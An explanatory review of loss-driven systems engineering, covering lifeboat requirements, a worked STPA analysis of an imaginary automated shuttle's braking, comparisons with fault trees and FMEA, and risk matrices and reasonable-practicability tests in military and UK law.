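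In one scenario, a crew member falls seriously ill. The vehicle has to get the patient to a hospital or hospital ship within 24 hours of undocking, without making the condition worse. The patient may have a broken spine, so the vehicle has to admit someone who can't bend and may need to slow down more gently than usual during reentry. The medical attendant will be busy and may not be a pilot, so the vehicle has to fly itself once someone has chosen the destination.

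Where to land is harder to decide. Landing close to the hospital is best for the patient, but it puts more people on the ground at risk and requires precise control, which means wings or rockets. A remote landing zone is safer for bystanders and allows the vehicle to use parachutes, but it adds a journey to the hospital. Both concerns are about safety, so agreement between the specialties wouldn't remove the conflict. Someone has to weigh one group's risk against the other's before the designers can choose what kind of vehicle to build.

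The other emergency is a fire, an explosion or a leak that forces everybody off the station. The crew must board and detach within two minutes. Fire could block the route to a single vehicle, so the station needs at least two. In the rush, nobody can guarantee who will end up in which one, so each crew member must be able to operate either one alone, even a scientist or a passenger with no flight training. The vehicles therefore need to be fully automated after someone picks a landing zone. But an explosion may have damaged the vehicle or surrounded it with debris, and then somebody may need to steer by hand. The vehicle may have to wait up to 24 hours in orbit for the right position, and the crew may wait another two hours on the surface for transport.

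This derivation is the best part of the article because each requirement comes from asking how the previous solution could fail. A team that started with the goal "carry the crew home" might have stopped at one vehicle and a trained pilot.

Safety and reliability conflict while the vehicle is docked. A safety engineer wants many sensors running to alert the station quickly to a leak or an overheating battery. A reliability engineer wants the vehicle dormant, with few or no sensors powered, and would leave the monitoring to the station. Cureton recommends balancing the two but says the methods for doing so are outside the scope of his article.

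Some invented figures illustrate the trade-off in deciding how long to run a lifeboat's sensors. Suppose a sensor fails on average once in 100,000 hours of operation. If it runs for all 90 days, or 2,160 hours, it has about a 2% chance of failing before the trip home. If it runs for ten minutes a day, or 15 hours in total, the chance falls to about 0.015%. But a leak could then go unnoticed for almost a day, which is hard to accept in a lifeboat that people may need within two minutes. The engineers might keep a few sensors running to detect faults that would immediately make the vehicle useless, and turn the others on once a day. To do that, they need the evacuation time, the failure rates and a list of urgent faults, and specialists in any one field are unlikely to have all three.

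The example shows what good practice looks like, but it is weaker as evidence for LDSE because a capable team seems to have worked out much of it a quarter of a century before anyone used the term. Cureton, who doesn't discuss this weakness, was chief systems engineer on Rockwell's Assured Crew Return Vehicle team and took operational details from that work. The papers he cites for all three missions date from 1990 and 1992. A sceptic could use the example to argue that the new name adds little.

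### Specialists who do not share information

The lifeboat calculation works only if the reliability engineer tells the safety engineer the failure rates. Scott Jackson uses the word "siloism" for people's reluctance to share information with other specialists on a project. Jackson doesn't think loss-driven projects are more prone to siloism than others, but it could do them more harm because they use many specialties. He focuses on a remedy rather than the cause.

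His remedy is the integrated product team, a group of specialists from several fields who are jointly responsible for one part of the system. An aircraft project might have one team for the airframe, one for avionics and one for propulsion. Each has a leader whose duties include making the specialists share what they know and balancing their demands. The project's organisation chart then matches the structure of the product, and engineers should discover conflicting or duplicate requirements within a team instead of between departments.

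Jackson quotes a project management paper that praises such teams but offers no comparison of projects with and without them. The arrangement could also replace one kind of silo with another. If the shuttle's doors could open while it moves, that hazard would involve both the doors and the drive system, and the two product teams could each assume that the other had dealt with it. Jackson allows for teams that cut across the whole project, such as one for cost, and a project could set up a similar team for a serious loss.

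He also advises each team to include only the specialties that contribute directly to its part. This keeps meetings small, but someone has to decide which specialties qualify. A manager who thinks of doors as mechanical might leave out the security engineer, and the team might then fail to consider who can send the unlock command.

Others describe the same problem in industry. Fockel, Schubert and colleagues, from the research institute Fraunhofer IEM and BMW, report that carmakers carry out new security analyses separately from long-established safety analyses, which hinders communication and adds work. Span writes from experience that teams designing cyber-physical systems often have no security expert, and he concluded from his analysis of such teams that training alone wouldn't be enough.

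Brtis and McEvilley say that if an organisation can't unify its specialties, the engineers should at least find a way to work together. They could keep their own methods and agree on points at which to exchange results, much as in Endler's workshop. This would avoid a reorganisation and might deliver a good part of the benefit.

### Does unifying the specialties pay?

In the founding article, Brtis and McEvilley expected less duplicated work, a more complete view of possible losses and fewer conflicts between solutions. They also expected less data to manage, solutions that serve several specialties at once, and specialists who learn from each other. Brtis and Cureton called these benefits "potential" in 2022, and Brtis still called them "expected" in 2025. The only LDSE article in INCOSE's February 2026 magazine was the reprint of Endler's. None of these publications mentions anyone in the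 initiative having measured the benefits.

The transport industry has made larger claims. A panel of the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a professional body, worked with INCOSE's British branch on IET's *How Loss-Driven Systems Engineering (LDSE) can revolutionise approaches to safety and loss*. The panel expects an integrated approach to improve safety and quality, reduce costs and simplify compliance. It cites figures for transport in general. US motor vehicle deaths per 10,000 registered vehicles fell by 95% between 1913 and 2020, and commercial aviation had 0.07 deaths per billion passenger miles, against 7.3 for people in cars and light trucks. Almost all of that improvement came before LDSE existed, when the specialties worked separately, so the figures aren't evidence for LDSE.

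The panel has a better argument about connected vehicles. Ordinary defects usually appear gradually, which gives the manufacturer time for a recall, but an attacker could strike several fleets at once and without warning. A safety engineer who relies on recalls therefore needs to hear from a security engineer, whatever a study of average benefits might find.

Span's work is the most detailed on the claim that teams should start from losses early. His method, EGRESS, produces security goals before a team has an architecture. He lists the losses that stakeholders won't accept and the hazards that could lead to them, then writes goals to prevent those hazards. Next, he imagines how an attacker could misuse the system, marks the functions that security depends on, and checks that each has a goal.

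Span applied EGRESS to two concepts, one for managing traffic in space and one for off-road navigation. In the navigation example, the final check showed that no goal covered the function of confirming that external connections are genuine, so he added an eleventh goal. EGRESS therefore exposed an omission from its own earlier steps when fixing it took almost no effort. An ordinary security review might also have found the omission, but Span had no comparison group to test this.

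Span acknowledges that it would take years of data from working systems to prove that EGRESS makes them more secure. He relies instead on Karl Popper's idea that a scientific theory has to be open to refutation, and argues that neither his examples nor the experts who reviewed his work refuted the hypothesis. This argument isn't convincing, because Popper wanted tests that a theory could fail, and it is hard to see how these could have failed. Span was applying his own method to systems that existed only as concepts, and a reviewer who raises no objection hasn't tested the method. A small experiment would be more informative. Ten teams would work from the same brief, five of them using EGRESS, and paid outsiders who didn't know which teams had used it would look for serious flaws in the designs.

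Other researchers have studied joint work on safety and security without using the LDSE label. Two small or medium-sized suppliers to air traffic management tried the CHASSIS method, and the researchers concluded that it was easy to use and that people benefited from reusing techniques and information across the two fields. The trials were very small, with two participants in the radio systems study, according to an addendum on the case studies by Raspotnig, Karpati and Opdahl.

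*Empirical Studies of Methods for Safety and Security Co-analysis of Autonomous Boat* (Torkildson, Li and colleagues, 2018) compares three methods for analysing safety and security together, using Revolt, a boat then under development. The team compared them because researchers had proposed many such methods without evaluating them thoroughly. The comparison can help an engineer choose between joint methods, but it doesn't include a team that analysed safety and security separately.

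Slides by Torkildson and colleagues distinguish four relationships between safety and security. Safety may depend on security, as when the shuttle's brakes are safe only if nobody can forge a command to release them. The two may reinforce each other, they may conflict, as they do over locked doors, or they may be independent. Joint work can save effort where requirements reinforce each other and expose problems where they conflict, but where they are independent it adds coordination work without either benefit. The value of joint work is therefore likely to depend on a project's mix of requirements, and a connected shuttle probably has more to gain than a footbridge.

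Cost has had even less attention. *Will safety-security co-engineering pay off?* notes the lack of business justifications for joint work and applies a cost model to two industrial cases, one in space and one in medical devices. Simulations with data from the two cases suggest an improvement in quality. This is encouraging, but the simulations depend on the model's assumptions and can't replace a record of what happened on finished projects.

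Researchers could collect such records. In 2011 and 2012 the Software Engineering Institute (2014), a defence industry association and an IEEE society surveyed system developers about their engineering practices and project performance, and found a clear relationship between the two. A similar survey could record whether the loss specialists worked together and how many duplicated analyses, conflicting requirements and late redesigns each project had. These problems are common enough for a survey of ordinary size to detect a difference, whereas fatal accidents are usually too rare. The analysis would have to allow for the likelihood that well-run projects do many things well at once.

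## How are losses traced to design constraints?

Engineers need constraints because a goal such as "nobody should get hurt" is too general to design a brake from. Constraints are limits on what the design may do, such as how late it may start braking. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the most developed procedure for deriving constraints from losses. It has four steps, and the engineers label each result with the losses it relates to, so that anyone who later wants to relax a constraint can look up which losses it is meant to prevent.

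### Leveson's accident model

STPA depends on a different view of accidents than the one safety engineers have traditionally held. They have pictured an accident as a chain of events, most of them failures. In an example from the *STPA Handbook*, moisture gets into a tank, corrosion weakens the metal, and the tank bursts under pressure and injures someone. Engineers can break the chain at any link, for instance by putting a barrier around the tank. They can also estimate the probability of each event and combine the estimates. This approach works well if the parts behave in the finished system as they do on a test bench and don't affect one another indirectly.

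Leveson's model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats a system as safe while its behaviour stays within certain constraints, and attributes accidents to inadequate control of that behaviour. The control might come from an interlock, a pilot, a maintenance rule or a regulator. A broken part can make control inadequate, but so can a late signal or two conflicting orders, even when nothing is broken.

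The Handbook's examples include NASA's Mars Polar Lander. The spacecraft used engines to slow its descent, and its software had to shut them off at landing. Sensors on the legs signalled the landing, but they also gave a false signal when the legs unfolded in the air. Engineers knew about the false signal, but nobody put it in the software requirements, perhaps because the software was not supposed to be running at that point. The programmers had started the software early to even out the processor's workload, and it shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface.

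Thomas (2024) describes the crash as a control loop. A controller sends commands to a process and uses feedback to update its process model, a stored estimate of the process's state. The lander's process model indicated that the spacecraft was on the ground while it was still in the air, so the software shut off the engines, as its rules required. A more reliable sensor would not have helped, because it would have picked up the same vibration.

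In another of the Handbook's examples, a car rental company in Washington State fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The device therefore disabled cars being carried on ferries, and the ferries came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived to clear the decks.

The controller in such a loop can be a thermostat, a pilot or an AI system. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) covers the case of an AI system.

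### The shuttle's braking command

The first step is to name losses and hazards. Two losses are enough for the imaginary shuttle: someone dies or is injured (L-1), and the town loses the service (L-2). The hazards are states of the whole shuttle:

- H-1: The shuttle is too close to a person or object ahead to stop in time. [L-1, L-2]
- H-2: The shuttle slows too sharply for its standing passengers or for the vehicle behind. [L-1]
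- H-3: The shuttle is standing where other traffic could hit it. [L-1, L-2]

The Handbook recommends no more than about seven to ten hazards at this stage. Inverting H-1 gives the constraint that the shuttle must always keep enough distance to stop, which is correct but too general to design from.

In the second step, the engineers draw the control structure, a diagram of who commands what. The remote supervisor is at the top and can order the shuttle to stop or resume. The driving computer is below the supervisor and can send a Brake command of a chosen strength. The brakes and wheels are below the computer. Commands run down the diagram and feedback runs up. The computer receives wheel speeds and the pedestrian detector's labels, and the supervisor receives video and fault alerts.

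The engineers then check whether each controller gets the information it needs for its decisions. They can find a problem from the drawing alone. For example, if the video takes a second to arrive, a supervisor who orders the shuttle to resume sees the road as it was a second earlier.

The third step is to find unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to a hazard in a particular context. The context is essential because nobody would include a command that was always unsafe. There are four types of unsafe control action, and an analysis may find several of each type or none.

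| Type | Unsafe use of the Brake command | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | The computer does not brake when a person is in the shuttle's path | H-1 |
| Provided when harmful | The computer brakes hard when the path is clear and passengers are standing | H-2 |
| Provided when harmful | The computer brakes to a halt on a level crossing | H-3 |
| Wrong timing or order | At 8 metres per second, the computer brakes too late for the brakes to take hold within half a second of a person coming within 20 metres | H-1 |
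| Wrong duration | The computer ends braking before the shuttle has stopped for a person | H-1 |
| Wrong duration | The computer keeps the brakes on at a junction after the path has cleared | H-3 |

The half second comes from the shuttle's stopping distance, which at that speed takes up the detector's whole range. The engineers list an entry even if a backup exists, because in the worst case the backup fails too. The Handbook describes the four types as provably complete, but the proof covers only the types, so someone still has to identify specific features of the route, such as the level crossing.

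In the fourth step, the engineers write loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might give an unsafe command or why a correct command might not have its intended effect. The first scenario below explains the late braking in the table.

Suppose the shuttle stopped too often for carrier bags in early trials, so the developers made the computer wait to brake until the detector had given an object the same label in three pictures in a row. At ten pictures a second, the wait is normally 0.3 seconds. The brakes need another 0.2 seconds to take hold, and the total of 0.5 seconds just meets the limit. A woman then pushes a bicycle across the road, and the detector labels her "pedestrian" twice, "cyclist" twice and "pedestrian" three times. Its specification allows either label, but each change restarts the count, so the computer waits for seven pictures, or 0.7 seconds.

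The brakes now take hold after 0.9 seconds, when the shuttle has covered 7.2 of its 20 metres. It brakes at 2 metres per second squared over the other 12.8 metres and reaches her at √(8² − 2 × 2 × 12.8), or about 3.6 metres per second (13 km/h). The detector, computer and brakes have all met their specifications.

Three more scenarios are shorter:

- The wheels lock on ice and the wheel-speed sensors correctly report zero. The computer takes the shuttle to be stationary and releases the brakes while it is still sliding towards someone. The Handbook describes a similar problem with an aircraft's anti-skid system.
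- The shuttle stops for a child. The supervisor sees the child leave and orders the shuttle to resume, but a second child has stepped out since the camera took that picture.
- The computer sends the right command, but a leak has emptied one of the two brake circuits.

The engineers write a constraint for each scenario, in the same order:

1. A change in an object's label must not restart the wait before braking.
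2. The computer must not end braking until the shuttle has stopped relative to the road, even if its wheels have locked.
3. An order to resume must not override braking for an object that is still in the shuttle's path.
4. The loss of one brake circuit must leave enough braking to stop within the detector's range.

Engineers who looked only for component failures could find the fourth constraint but not the first, because no component fails in the scenario the first comes from. If someone proposes going back to the simpler counting rule a year later, engineers can use the record to trace the constraint to late braking, then to H-1 and L-1.

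### Working back from an event, or forward from a part

Bell Laboratories developed fault tree analysis in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) divides it into four steps. Analysts choose an unwanted event, work out which events could directly cause it, and repeat this for each cause until they reach basic events. They then look for the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of basic events that cause the unwanted event.

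For the shuttle, the unwanted event might be "the brakes don't respond". This happens if both circuits fail or if the pump that feeds them fails. Suppose each circuit fails once in 1,000 attempts to brake. If the failures are independent, both circuits fail together once in a million attempts. If the pump fails once in 100,000 attempts, it is ten times as likely to cause the event as a failure of both circuits. The team couldn't have learned this from STPA alone, and it means they should spend their money on a second pump.

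Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works in the opposite direction. Analysts list the components, consider how each could fail, and trace the effects up to the whole system. They usually score each failure for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores to get a risk priority number. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues applied FMEA to a car's collision avoidance system in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (2017), using scores from 1 to 5. A failure to switch from automatic to manual braking got 5 × 4 × 4 = 80. An attacker impersonating a sensor got only 5 × 1 × 3 = 15, although the effect could be just as severe. The researchers warn that such numbers can mislead.

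| Stage | STPA | Fault tree analysis | FMEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Losses and hazards | One unwanted event, usually a failure | Each component |
| Picture of the system | Controllers, commands and feedback | Events linked by "and" and "or" | A breakdown into parts and their functions |
| What analysts look for | Commands that are unsafe in some context | Combinations of events that cause the unwanted one | Ways for each part to fail |
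| How they explain it | Scenarios, with or without a failure | Basic events at the ends of the branches | Causes and effects of each failure |
| Result | Constraints on the design | Minimal cut sets, often with probabilities | A ranked list of failures |

The icy road example shows why an analysis's starting point matters. An FMEA team would consider what happens if a wheel-speed sensor sticks at zero, and it might add a second sensor of the same type. But if the wheels locked, both sensors would correctly report zero, so the second sensor would address the sensor failure but not the problem caused by locked wheels.

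Slides from INCOSE sort scenarios by whether something fails and whether the result is unsafe. They assign harmless failures to FMEA, unsafe scenarios without a failure to STPA, and unsafe scenarios with a failure to several methods, including fault trees. This division is useful but oversimplified. Sulaman and colleagues explain that engineers have extended FMEA to software, where the "failure" may just be incorrect behaviour. An experienced analyst using that version might well write down "brakes too late" and then find the counting rule.

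Engineers can also start STPA with less of a design. They need only one controller, one command and one process to control, while fault trees and FMEA need components to analyse.

### What the comparisons found

The Handbook claims that in all the evaluations it refers to, STPA found every causal scenario that the older methods found and many more, in much less time. Leveson and colleagues compared STPA with the aviation industry's standard safety assessment on an aircraft wheel brake, and reported that STPA found additional hazards involving software, human factors and operations. Sulaman and colleagues summarise two similar comparisons. In one, Ishimatsu and colleagues applied STPA to a Japanese cargo spacecraft and found all the causes in its fault trees, as well as others. In the other, Fleming and colleagues analysed a procedure for changing altitude over oceans and found 19 safety requirements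 missing from the official documents.

Sulaman and colleagues point out that many of the comparisons favouring STPA came from its developers or people who worked with them. The extra findings may be real, but a team has an advantage that doesn't come from the method itself when it is expert in that method and reanalyses a system others have already analysed.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner ran a controlled experiment with 21 students, randomly assigned to three groups of seven. Each group worked on three systems (train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system), using a different method on each after two hours of training in that method. On average, fault trees produced 23% of all the software safety requirements that the groups wrote down and took 88 minutes, FMEA produced 33% and took 94 minutes, and STPA produced 44% and took 116 minutes. STPA also covered more types of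 requirement.

Those percentages add up to 100, so they are shares of what the students produced, not of what the systems needed. A method that encouraged students to write more would score well even if much of what they wrote was unimportant. The figures also come from only nine group reports. The times contradict the claim that STPA takes less time, at least for beginners. They may understate the difference, because each session lasted two hours and the STPA groups used nearly all of it. However, the STPA groups wrote the most requirements per minute.

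The study by Sulaman and colleagues is smaller but more revealing, because it shows what each method missed. A researcher from Lund University with five years' experience applied STPA to the collision avoidance system, and a test consultant with 20 years in industry applied FMEA without consulting the STPA results. By their own estimate they took about the same time. The researcher found 22 hazards and the consultant found 21. (They use "hazard" loosely, for things like a missing signal.)

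The paper counts 13 hazards in common, which would leave nine that only STPA found. But in its matching table, two of the STPA hazards correspond to two FMEA entries each, so 11 STPA hazards had no FMEA counterpart and eight FMEA entries had no STPA counterpart. Three of the hazards that only STPA found were forms of unnecessary braking. Only the consultant found the failure to switch to manual braking and the attacker impersonating a sensor. The 2018 Handbook tells analysts to consider forged feedback, so a more recent STPA should catch the attacker.

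The overlap between the two analysts' lists gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both missed. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a pond, by catching two samples and counting the fish that appear in both. With duplicates merged, one list has 22 hazards, the other has 19, and 11 are on both, which suggests a total of 22 × 19 / 11 = 38. The analysts found 30 between them, so they may have missed about eight. The formula assumes that the analyses were independent and that every hazard was equally easy to find, so the number missed could be quite different, but it is unlikely to be zero.

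Other comparisons rate the methods without counting what they miss. Sun, Li and Zio (2022), in *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods*, used a model of technology acceptance to judge four methods applied to an automatic emergency brake, and discuss combining the methods. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* concludes that STPA is a better choice than functional hazard analysis, in which engineers consider how each function of a system could fail.

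STPA probably leads analysts to more problems with software and interactions, since both its developers and the Stuttgart researchers found more with it. The evidence that it finds everything the other methods find is much weaker. The collision avoidance study is a good argument for using two methods and, if possible, two analysts on a system that could kill someone.

### Analysts, stopping points and long lists

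Some engineers object that STPA gives no probabilities. Leveson replies that nobody can know these probabilities for software or for a design that doesn't exist yet.

The results also depend on who does the analysis. In the collision avoidance study, the effect of the method can't be separated from that of the analyst, and Sulaman and colleagues expect two analysts with the same information to reach different results. In *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, Hulme and Stanton measured agreement between analysts, using 30 experts and three methods for investigating past accidents, including CAST, which uses the same accident model as STPA. Agreement was only weak to moderate for all three methods, although it was significantly better for CAST. Finding possible accidents takes at least as much judgement as explaining one that has happened, so agreement is unlikely to be much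 better for STPA.

One remedy is to give analysts more structure. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) proposes a formal way of writing scenarios to help beginners who get stuck and let reviewers check for gaps. Overlap between the steps also helps. For example, if an analyst mistakes a command for feedback, the later search for missing or late feedback should lead to the same scenarios. Neither remedy helps with a level crossing that nobody has mentioned, so people who know the route should take part in the analysis.

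Critics also complain that an analyst never knows when to stop. For example, the Handbook's list of reasons why a computer might not register a landing ends with "Etc." Fleming and colleagues suggest stopping once the causes are detailed enough for the team to design an effective countermeasure. In the bicycle scenario, the team doesn't need to find out why the detector changes its labels, because the first constraint protects the woman whatever the reason. This is a sensible rule for deciding how deeply to analyse a scenario, but the team can't use it to judge whether it has found all the scenarios.

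The results can also be hard to manage. If the shuttle had 15 commands with six unsafe uses each, as Brake has, and each unsafe use had five scenarios, the team would have 450 scenarios. Unlike FMEA, STPA has no step for ranking its results. The Handbook suggests ranking the losses and giving each result the rank of the loss it leads to. But all six unsafe uses of the Brake command can lead to someone's death, so they would all get the same rank.

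A team can avoid much of the ranking by considering cost first. The rule about labels takes a few lines of code and some testing, so the team can adopt it without working out how often people push bicycles across the road. A second brake circuit costs much more, so the team will want to know how much risk it removes, which a fault tree can help estimate.

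## How is possible loss weighed against capability?

Somebody has to decide how much capability to give up to avoid a loss. A second brake circuit, for example, costs money that the town could spend on more shuttles, and a lower speed protects pedestrians but lengthens every journey. The NIST guide by Ross, Winstead and McEvilley and the US military's safety standard both start from possible losses. The guide leaves probability out of the decision about what needs protection and brings it in later, while the standard uses it from the first assessment.

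### Judging a loss before its cause

Ross and colleagues divide reasoning about a loss into five elements. The table applies them to the imaginary shuttle's video recordings of its passengers.

| Element | What the team works out | Passenger footage |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Which asset, where and for how long | Every copy, from recording to deletion, including any at the repair contractor |
| Significance | How bad the loss would be | Strangers learn who travels where, and nobody can undo that |
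| Confidence | How strong the evidence of protection has to be | A test by outside specialists as well as the supplier's word |
| Cause | How the loss could happen, and has happened before | A stolen laptop, a guessed password, an email to the wrong address |
| Addressing | Which measures prevent or limit the loss | Encrypt the footage and delete it after a day |

The first three elements establish how much protection the asset needs. The last two are about providing it.

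As in the guide's example of the flat tyre, the team judges significance without considering how the loss would happen, how likely it is or whether anyone would intend it. The judgement therefore still holds if someone thinks of a new cause, and the team can make it before there is a design with failure rates to estimate. Judging significance this way also prevents the common mistake of recording a theft's consequences as minor because a manager thinks the theft unlikely. Ross and colleagues point out that significance is not a measure of risk. Engineers can still use probabilities later, in the guide's separate process for managing risk.

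Ross and colleagues treat causes in a similar way. The team asks how a loss can happen, but doesn't have to ask which way is most likely. Nobody can know every form of adversity in advance, so Ross and colleagues consider it prudent to focus on controlling the effect.

The control can have either of two objectives. *Loss prevention* means keeping the loss from occurring, even if something bad happens. If a thief steals properly encrypted footage, the passengers still keep their privacy. *Loss limitation* means restricting how far a loss spreads, how long it lasts, how much of a service it removes or how much data it involves. If the operator keeps footage for one day instead of 30, an intruder who copies the archive gets about a thirtieth as much, however he got in.

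But the same rule could destroy the evidence of a collision that nobody reports until the following week. Ross and colleagues accept that limiting one loss may mean tolerating another, much as Cureton's lifeboat designers had to choose between running their sensors and preserving them. Stakeholders may also value the same asset differently, and someone has to settle the disagreement.

The best reason for leaving probability out at first is that intelligent attackers adapt to defences. Tyre punctures happen by chance, so past ones are a fair guide to future ones, but a thief looks for the unprotected route. Suppose that nine in ten past thefts of footage involved stolen laptops. Once the operator encrypts the laptops, thieves have a reason to try the online archive instead, and the old figures no longer describe what they will do. Deleting the footage early works against both routes but not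 against someone who watches the live video, so the team still has to think about causes.

### Ranking by severity and probability

A town with a limited budget needs to consider how likely a loss is as well as how significant it would be. A flood that destroys the depot might be a bigger loss than a collision at the station crossing, but if the flood happens once in 500 years and the collision once in ten, the town should probably spend money on the crossing first.

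The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012) defines risk as a combination of a mishap's severity and its probability. Engineers put each hazard into one of four severity categories. "Catastrophic" covers a death or a loss of at least $10 million, while "negligible" covers losses below $100,000 and injuries that don't cause anyone to miss a day of work. They then choose a probability level and look up the risk in a matrix.

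| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

There is also a level called "eliminated", for hazards that no longer exist. Engineers can't reach it with training, warnings or protective equipment.

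An official with the right authority must accept any remaining risk before anyone is exposed to it. For serious and high risks, a representative of the users must also agree. The matrix therefore affects who decides whether to accept a risk, as well as what the engineers fix first.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* describes such a matrix as a way of screening issues to find which need treatment first and which can wait. This would help with the hundreds of scenarios that STPA might produce for the shuttle. Similarly, Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), expects employers to consider only reasonably foreseeable causes of harm, because formally addressing every hazard would be an excessive and largely useless burden. But whether they should consider an unlikely event, such as an earthquake, depends on how bad the consequences would be.

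A risk matrix discards too much information. It rates a wing mirror that breaks every week, a frequent mishap of negligible severity, as medium risk, the same as a fatal collision with a probability below one in a million. It also classes both one death and eight deaths as catastrophic.

A matrix can also rank risks in the wrong order. On the standard's example scale, "remote" runs from one in a million to one in a thousand over the life of an item, and "occasional" from one in a thousand to one in a hundred. Take a $10 million loss with a probability of two in a million, and a $900,000 loss with a probability of one in 200. The first has an expected cost of $20 and a serious risk level. The second has an expected cost of $4,500, 225 times as much, but only a medium risk level. An organisation that couldn't survive losing $10 million might reasonably give the first risk extra weight, but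 hardly enough to outweigh a 225-fold difference in expected cost.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) gives an example of the same fault from an earlier edition of the military standard, involving environmental damage from leaking fuel. The researchers were developing a quantitative tool, so they had an interest in criticizing matrices, but anyone can check the arithmetic. A team can avoid the problem by ranking the numbers themselves if it has usable ones, but otherwise the matrix may make a guess look more reliable than it is.

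For software, the Department of Defense partly abandons the method. Its standard states that estimating the probability that a software function will fail is "difficult at best" and can't be based on historical data. Engineers instead combine severity with how much control the software has over the hardware. If the shuttle's driving computer could kill someone before any person or independent device could intervene, its software would go into the most demanding class. The team would have to analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth for safety. If the team skipped that work, it would have to record the software's contribution to risk as high.

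This is close to the aim of Ross and colleagues' "confidence" element, under which worse consequences require stronger evidence. The disagreement is therefore greatest for hardware with a long service record, where probabilities are also most trustworthy.

DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that a Pentagon working group had found 62 gaps in the military standard and was considering whether to revise it, cancel it or replace parts of it with civilian standards.

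### When is a further measure unreasonable?

Both documents advise engineers to try the most effective kind of measure first. Ross and colleagues took their order of measures for security from system safety. For the station crossing, the engineers would first try to remove the hazard by routing the shuttle elsewhere. If they couldn't, they would alter the design to reduce the danger, perhaps by lowering the top speed. They would then add devices such as an independent emergency brake, then warnings such as a horn, and finally signs and training. The military standard advises against relying on signs and training alone where someone could die.

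The engineers also need a rule for when to stop improving security. Ross and colleagues consider a system adequately secure when it reaches a minimum level and is "as secure as reasonably practicable", meaning that further improvement would require a disproportionate sacrifice. The sacrifice can be in performance, which includes capability, so a reduction in passengers carried can count against added protection. The engineers may also refuse an improvement that would break one of the system's constraints or require an unacceptable change in how people operate it. The stopping point may change during the system's life, because experience can raise either the minimum or what is practicable.

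The idea is adapted from safety engineering. *An Expected Value Approach to "As Safe as Reasonably Practicable"* (Everett, 2026) traces NASA's safety version to a 2011 handbook. NASA reasons that it has an ethical obligation to minimise harm, so it shouldn't stop improving a spacecraft's safety merely because the spacecraft has reached the minimum level.

British law has a much older test. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal considered whether it had been reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of a road in a mine. As HSE recounts, one judge described weighing the risk against the sacrifice of money, time or trouble. The owner could leave a measure out only if the sacrifice was in "gross disproportion" to the risk. A measure is therefore still compulsory if the sacrifice only slightly outweighs the benefit. HSE believes that greater risks should require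 a larger disproportion, but it has no formula for this.

HSE's guidance counts lost productivity as a sacrifice, so a shuttle operator could include the capability it would lose by carrying fewer passengers. The operator's ability to pay doesn't count, because otherwise a poor company could run a more dangerous service than a rich one. The US military standard gives projects more leeway. It calls for the lowest acceptable risk "within the constraints of cost, schedule, and performance", so a project can set its budget first.

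The two systems also place the burden of proof differently. In a British prosecution, section 40 of the Health and Safety at Work Act reverses the usual burden, as HSE's *Proving the offence* explains, so the defendant has to show that doing more was not reasonably practicable. The standard is the balance of probabilities, according to Mondaq's *Health and safety at work*. The engineer who wanted a second brake circuit doesn't have to prove that it was worth the money. Under the military standard, the project has to document the risk and get an official to accept it, but nobody has to prove that a further measure would have been disproportionate. Ross and colleagues create no legal burden, but they require evidence for a claim that a system is adequately secure, so in practice the burden falls on whoever makes the claim.

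The word "gross" in the gross disproportion test is now in dispute. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025) reported that interpretations of "reasonably practicable" encouraged risk aversion and added cost and time. Its final report, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), recommended asking instead whether a measure is proportionate. *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, links this recommendation to *Quantum v Baker*, in which the court called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on the statute. The UK government accepted the principle of all 47 of the review's recommendations. In March 2026 the energy minister, Michael Shanks, told Parliament that improvements would start at once through guidance, ahead of legislation (Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, *Government Response to the Nuclear Regulatory Review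 2025*).

### Choosing between three shuttles

This invented example shows how much the choice of design depends on the rule. Suppose the town is offered three designs that differ mainly in speed. The last column shows the passenger figure minus 200 points for each unit of the injury rate.

| Design | Passengers a day | Injuries per million km | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 400 | 0.2 | 400 − 40 = 360 |
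| Medium | 600 | 0.6 | 600 − 120 = 480 |
| Fast | 750 | 2.0 | 750 − 400 = 350 |

If the town sets a limit of 0.5 injuries per million km, only the slow design qualifies, but the town would buy the medium one if it chose by highest score.

The limit is based on the assumption that no number of extra passengers can justify a rate above 0.5. This protects pedestrians, who bear much of the danger and may never ride the shuttle. But the rule doesn't reward lowering the rate further once a design meets the limit, and it accepts a rate of 0.49 while rejecting 0.51, although the two are nearly equal. The town also needs a reason for choosing 0.5, since a limit of 0.6 would allow the medium design.

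The score is based on the assumption that passengers and injuries can be exchanged at a constant rate. Suppose the fleet covers 100,000 km a year and runs on 300 days. One unit of the injury rate is then one injury every ten years, and 200 passengers a day is 60,000 trips a year, so the town is treating 600,000 trips as worth one injury. Some councillors who were happy with "200 points" might object to that. A broken wrist also counts the same as a death unless the town weights injuries by severity.

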